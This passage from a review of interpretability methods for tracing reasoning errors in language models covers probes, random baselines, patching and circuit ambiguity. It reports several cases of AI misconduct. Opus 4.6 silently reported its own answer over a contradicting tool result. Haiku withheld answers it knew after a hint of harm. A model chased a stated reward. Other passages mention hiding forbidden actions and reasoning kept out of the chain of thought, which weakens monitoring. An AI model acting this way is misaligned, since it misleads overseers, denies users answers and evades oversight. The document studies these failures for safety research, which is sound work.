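A description can score well without being true or even readable, so the two modules could in principle develop a private code. But the scores fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

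False statements are a bigger problem. The researchers checked descriptions against the text the model had been reading and found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed about the same throughout training. For instance, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Descriptions were right more often about general themes than about names and quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

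Removing a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other means. Their error checks compare claims with the text, so they don't cover claims about what the model was computing. The verbalizer is also a full language model and may add its own inferences, as can happen with Patchscopes.

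### When an early answer competes with later information

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored new information. Researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code, but rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

The descriptions suggested that Claude had computed 491 while reading the problem and later used this stored answer instead of the tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers think it registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the stored-answer explanation. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude read the problem and later outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's output.

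The number was correct, so this was a misleading report, not a reasoning error. But the same competition would produce a wrong answer if Claude's first calculation were wrong and the tool were right. The graph only estimates how much each feature contributed, so a more direct test would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features and see whether Claude then reports 492.

"Answer thrashing" is closer to a reasoning error. In this failure, Opus 4.6 repeatedly writes a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its written calculations keep giving the right one, 24. The researchers suspected that the model had memorized mathematics problems with wrong answers attached, and they used the autoencoder to investigate. If they are right, a memorized answer overrides a correct calculation, so the autoencoder's descriptions should mention 48 before the calculation begins, and the training data should contain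 the problem with that answer. A developer can check both. Outside researchers couldn't do so for similar errors in Claude Sonnet 4, where the last written step was right but the final answer was wrong.

The failure seems to be rare. *Answer Thrashing*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that it occurs in about 0.01 percent of transcripts and is about 70 percent less common in that model than in Opus 4.6. In most cases the model eventually recovers.

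### Wrong answers that are not reasoning errors

The most complete account of wrong answers in a commercial model concerns questions the model can easily answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku got all 129 two-option questions right. Its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when the experimenters added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer.

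Internally, the model still distinguished the right option from the wrong one in about 93 percent of cases, but a feature associated with refusing harmful requests interfered with the attention heads that normally select the right option. Suppressing that single feature raised accuracy from 48.1 to 93 percent. With two options, 48.1 percent is about what guessing would give, whereas a model that consistently withheld the right answer would score close to zero, so the interference seems to have disrupted the choice more than it reversed it. As with Yu's placeholders, the added words caused the errors through a mechanism inside the model.

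The model had the answer and failed to give it because of the supposed harm, so this result does little to explain why models fail to combine facts. The same caution applies to a case in which Opus 4.6 was told that even numbers would earn a reward, then answered a request for an odd number with 42. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a hidden state, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference to the model's state. Odd answers became more common, so the description had captured something that influenced the choice. The behaviour was fragile, though, and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

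The researchers also examined early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had identified the user as a native speaker of that language. This led them to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. This makes the explanation more likely, though only training without those examples could confirm it.

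### Solving problems without writing the steps

Tracing a behaviour back to its origin in this way has become a larger part of Anthropic's research. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms in neural networks. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey's examples of unwanted behaviour include attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, so the new priorities won't necessarily produce more research on reasoning errors.

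One reason for the change is that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone, so the finding isn't limited to a research system. Lindsey also notes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Together with the earlier hop-count results for commercial models, these findings suggest that recent systems can do more of their reasoning where a reader can't see it.

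This makes internal diagnosis more valuable, because a bare answer gives the reader no written steps to search for the first error. Suppose Opus 4.5 had got the sum above wrong. If 42 were clearly readable in its layers, the error would probably be in the last addition. If 21 were readable but 42 never appeared, the multiplication would be the first step to check.

In the studies by Kirin and by Subhnil and colleagues, classifiers given only the written reasoning judged attempts about as well as probes on hidden states. That result depends on how much of the reasoning is in the text. If the text omits the steps where the model goes wrong, the hidden states may still contain evidence of them.

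A model that can solve a problem without writing the steps may still write them in its chain of thought. A model that is better at unwritten reasoning may also make fewer errors in it, but when it does make one, the text may not show where the error occurred.

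## How far the diagnostic methods can be trusted

Diagnoses of reasoning errors rely on kinds of methods that can produce plausible explanations even of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such results from probes, searches for interpretable features, and even causal analyses, all applied to networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests and some matched by chance.

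### Comparing with an untrained network

The paper's simplest example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A probe on its hidden states still classified film reviews as positive or negative more accurately than chance. Random layers scramble the words of a review but don't erase them, so a probe can learn which patterns occur in positive reviews.

Guessing is therefore too weak a comparison. The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

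p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

The paper compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies. With only 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.048. Probes on every layer of the trained model were clearly better than guessing at classifying reviews, but none was significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on the copies. For the other layers, the probe's score is no evidence that training put the information there, though the information may still be present.

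What a probe's result shows depends on the baseline it is compared with. To test whether Pythia-160M has learned where places are, the paper kept the original embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone already explained about 45 percent of the variation in the places' coordinates, and passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38 percent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network. A fully randomised copy would not have shown how much of the location information was already in the embeddings. Shuffling the labels is another possible baseline, but it tests only whether the probe is fitting noise.

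Probes can get similar scores for quite different reasons. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports scores of about 0.7 (1 would be perfect) for probes of two properties of geometric constraints in eight models. It found that training accounted for 0.17 to 0.22 of the score for one property. For the other, randomly initialised networks reached 0.68 to 0.69, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained ones.

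Researchers could run the same test on probes that predict errors. They would keep the record of which questions the real model got wrong but take the hidden states from a randomised copy. If the probe still predicts the errors almost as well, it is probably using the words of the question.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random label. A hidden state can't contain a label that the experimenter has just made up, so a probe that predicts it must have learned it. They then calculate

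selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If one probe gets 97 percent on the real task and 80 percent on the control, and another gets 95 and 30 percent, the second is more trustworthy. It is slightly less accurate on the real task but does much worse on the control. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective.

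The control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* includes a version of the control in which all states at the same position in the reasoning share one random label, so a probe can predict the label only by detecting the position. For two-hop questions, researchers could give one random label to all questions that combine the same two relations. If a probe predicts this label on new questions, it can detect the kind of question, and it may predict errors merely because it has learned which kinds are hard.

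Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt to get the property out of the model. The method was about 94 percent accurate on parts of speech and 74 percent accurate on the random labels. This made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If the probe alone were responsible for the 74 percent, it should learn the random labels equally well from any set of representations. But good representations may make words easier to tell apart, and so make any labels easier to learn. A control task therefore also needs the comparison with a randomised network.

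### Readable but unused

A probe that passes both tests may still have found information that the network doesn't use. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked this gap during the training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For each of four kinds of task, he trained a probe to read a target variable at eight points in training. The probes were nearly perfect by step 1,000 of 143,000 in every model. The models' outputs took much longer to reflect the answer. In the largest model, the output's AUROC started at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the end of training.

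Xun then tested whether the probe's direction affected the answer. He added a step of length 1 in that direction to the hidden state and compared the effect with that of random directions:

z = (effect − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, z was between −2 and 2, which he counts as no detectable effect. Chance alone would produce about two results outside that range. Four of the five effects outside it made the answer worse, all within the first 2,000 steps. No model showed a detectable effect at the end of training, when the outputs of the three largest models had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.97.

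This last result suggests that those three models do use the variable but read it along some other direction. The direction that best separates two groups of hidden states may not be the one that later layers respond to. Xun's experiment therefore shows that this direction had little influence, but it doesn't rule out that the information had some.

The sizes also make it hard to compare results over time. In the largest model, the usual size of the hidden state's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16. A step of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the usual size early in training and less than half of it at the end, which may be why the early interventions did harm. Xun tried several strengths on the combinations that had shown no effect and still found no response. But in the two largest models, even the largest effect in the study would have been smaller than the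 typical effect of a random direction. The study also has no measurement before step 1,000, so it can't show how much the probe would already detect in an untrained network.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses gradients, rather than the probe's direction, to find the directions on which the right answer's score depends. In Pythia-1.4B, a probe got steadily better at identifying which items in the prompt belong together as the model trained, but the directions that affected the answer showed no matching trend.

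The bottleneck can be as late as the output layer, which turns the final hidden state into scores for tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that the hidden states of two Pythia models encoded whether a subject was singular or plural earlier in training than the models' outputs reflected it. In small training runs, raising the output layer's learning rate made the outputs catch up sooner. Because nothing else was changed, this is good evidence that the output layer caused the delay.

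A signal that researchers can read from a model's hidden states can reduce the error it seems to explain. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a 160-million-parameter model at a point in training when it chose the right name only 31.7 percent of the time, which is below chance. A direction in its hidden states encoded whether a name had appeared before, and this looked like a possible cause of the wrong choices. If it were the cause, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell with every increase in the amount removed, down to 23 percent. Researchers can guard against this kind of mistake by predicting in advance whether an intervention will increase or reduce errors, and by comparing its effect with that of interventions of the same size along other directions.

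### Patches that open unused pathways

Interventions can mislead in a different way, by making the network do something that it never does on ordinary text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a very small network. It has three hidden units for an input x:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the input through to the output. The unit h₁ carries the input but has no connection to the output, and h₂ affects the output but is zero for every input. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The difference of 4 in h₁ is split between the two units, so each rises by 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had patched h₃. The patch worked by activating h₂, which is normally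 zero, but the result makes it look as if the experimenter had found where the network represents its input.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda suggest removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patching again. Here that leaves h₂, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears. If the effect had remained, the patch would have passed the test.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example using a common steering method, which adds the average difference between two groups of internal states to the network's current state. This flipped the network's decision only by activating a unit that was inactive for every natural input. When the experimenters moved the altered state back into the range of natural states, the decision no longer flipped.

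Software can check for such states automatically. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for examining models that score text, measures how far a patched state a lies from the average natural state μ:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here Σ describes how natural states vary, so a deviation raises D more in directions where they vary little. The library flags states with D above 2. That limit would suit a state with a single number, but for a state with 4,000 numbers, D is typically about √4,000, or 63, even when the state is natural. Unless the library rescales D, it would be better to base the limit on D computed for natural states not used to estimate μ and Σ.

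Methods that learn which part of a state to patch carry an extra risk. In distributed alignment search, a training procedure looks for the part whose replacement best produces a chosen answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, start from the puzzling fact that such a part often changes the answer more than replacing the whole state does. They prove that, to a first approximation,

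effect of the whole state = effect of the part + effect of the rest

Part of a model's internal state can have a larger effect on the answer than the whole state only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of the whole state, so the rest must have had an opposing effect about twice as large as the whole state's. The procedure used to train the direction rewarded larger effects, so it selected a direction that left out the opposing part. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to matching the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

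Their remedy is to report the effect of replacing the whole state at the same place. Yu's patch of questions with placeholder names copied the whole state, so it avoids this problem. The problem matters more for a repair that uses a learned direction, because the size of the repair may reflect the training goal more than what went wrong.

### Components that compensate

Removing a component can be misleading even when the remaining states look normal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later one could make up for part of the loss. An experimenter who looks only at the final answer would underestimate the ablated layer's contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads in several models, although the compensation was incomplete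 and varied a lot.

One mechanism is known in some detail. In GPT-2 Small, certain heads copy a name to the output, and their activity makes some later "backup" heads pay less attention to that name. Without the copying heads, the backup heads pay more attention to it and promote it themselves. McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, measure how much of the repair comes from a component c:

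share of c = (y_c − x_c) / sum of (y − x) over all later components

where x is a component's contribution to the right answer before the ablation and y its contribution afterwards. Suppose that removing a head takes away 2 points of the right name's lead, but one later head contributes 0.9 more and another 0.6 more. The lead falls by only 0.5, and the two heads account for 60 and 40 percent of the repair.

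Experimenters can avoid underestimating a head by holding the later components at their original values, or by ablating the suspected backups too. They also need to say what they put in the head's place. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from another input. Li and colleagues corrected errors by setting heads to zero, so their result combined the loss of the heads, the reaction of later layers and the unusual value of zero.

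### Several explanations for one behaviour

An explanation can pass all of these tests while other explanations pass them equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that perfectly reproduced its behaviour on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as an algorithm predicted, including some matches for each algorithm. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

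The ambiguity grew with network size but shrank when one network had to learn several tasks. Large language models learn a huge number of tasks, so the counts for an XOR network may exaggerate the ambiguity in these models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains the ambiguity with an even smaller example. Two units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one with only B. These are the smallest circuits that do so, but interventions show that both are incomplete. If the input is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the network's output becomes 1, but a circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Dallas question had the same structure, since a chain through Texas and a direct shortcut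 both led to Austin.

More flexible methods make the ambiguity worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied methods that translate a network's hidden states into the variables of a simple algorithm. Researchers test a translation by swapping a variable's value between two inputs and checking whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network there is a translation that makes the two fit. Their non-linear translations passed the test 100 percent of the time even on randomly initialised Pythia models, which can't do the task. The translation had in effect learned the task itself, much as a flexible probe can.

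Linear translations came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model. Limiting the method to linear translations therefore helps, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a translation may be. Researchers can at least report results for several levels of complexity and for an untrained network.

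Different circuits don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits looked specialised, but they worked about as well on tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of them shared were enough for at least 99 percent of their performance. Finding one circuit for "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and another for a paraphrase therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the model processes the two wordings differently.

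The remedy is to test each circuit on the other condition and to repeat the extraction several times because circuits also differed between runs on the same kind of token. The evaluation must keep only the connections that the method selected. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, so the tests can detect at least some specialisation.

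*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative circuits are more common when a model has low confidence in its answer. Diagnoses may therefore be least certain for low-confidence errors, though models also often give wrong answers with high confidence.

### Assigning an error to a stage

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, offers a definition that makes claims about the location of an error testable. He describes a language model as a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes on tapes. Seven tapes hold the raw input, the token history, the rules for converting text to tokens, the model's weights, its hidden states and other temporary values, the scores from which it selects a token, and the text that the user sees. An intervention changes one tape, and the rest of the process then runs as usual. For an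 intervention at a given stage,

Δ = average error rate without the intervention − average error rate with it

The system is sensitive to the intervention if Δ isn't zero. A claim such as "this is a tokenisation error" is therefore a guess until an experiment shows that some permitted change in the tokens, with the same underlying text, changes the error rate.

Claude Sonnet 4's wrong answers after correct written steps disappeared when Rao and colleagues put the same steps into a new conversation. These errors illustrate the definition because they were sensitive to a change in the token history. Boman, who reports no experiments of his own, warns that such a result doesn't make the token history the only cause.

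The average can also hide an effect. An intervention that corrects 20 answers out of 100 and makes 20 others wrong has a Δ of zero, even though the stage matters. Researchers should therefore report corrections and new errors separately, and repeat the runs if the model selects tokens at random.

For two-hop questions, the definition is too coarse to choose between the internal explanations, because they all concern the tape with the hidden states.

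### Was the bridge entity found too late?

According to this diagnosis, the model fails the "Imagine" question because its representation of John Lennon forms after the layers that could have retrieved his wife's name. Biran and colleagues' timing data were mixed, and their back-patching repairs could have worked for other reasons. The table lists controls that would address the problems above.

| What might be wrong | Control | Result that would support the diagnosis |
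|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes retrieves Lennon itself | Repeat the timing with a readout that runs no further layers | The delay appears with both methods |
| The failed questions are harder | Compare questions with the same two relations, then shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among them | The real delay is longer than almost all shuffled ones |
| Lennon is readable but unused | In a successful run, replace the state above "Imagine" with the one above "Jolene" | The answer becomes Dolly Parton's husband |
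| Any disturbance would correct the error | Back-patch states from unrelated questions, with layers chosen on other questions | Only states that carry Lennon bring back "Yoko Ono" |
| The back-patched state is abnormal | Insert a state that the model itself computes for "John Lennon" at the lower layer | The error is still corrected |
| Later tokens compensate | Delay Lennon above "Imagine" in a successful run and look for him at later positions | The model fails if he is late everywhere |
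| Another explanation fits equally well | Leave the timing alone and weaken Lennon as a competing answer in the upper layers | This corrects fewer errors than supplying him earlier |
| The result depends on the wording | Use the same layers for new paraphrases | The corrections carry over |

Back-patching from other questions is a good first test because it adds little to the original experiment and its possible outcomes are easy to tell apart. If the model answers "Carl Dean" after receiving a state from the "Jolene" question, the state is supplying a bridge entity that the lower layers can use. If it answers "Yoko Ono", the repair does not depend on supplying Lennon earlier. If it switches to an unrelated name, that would suggest the patch mostly does damage.

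Researchers would also have to apply these controls to individual errors and report how many pass. In many of the failures, Patchscopes never detected the bridge entity in the hidden states at the song title or its equivalent. Until another method detects it there, nobody can tell whether the model identified it late.
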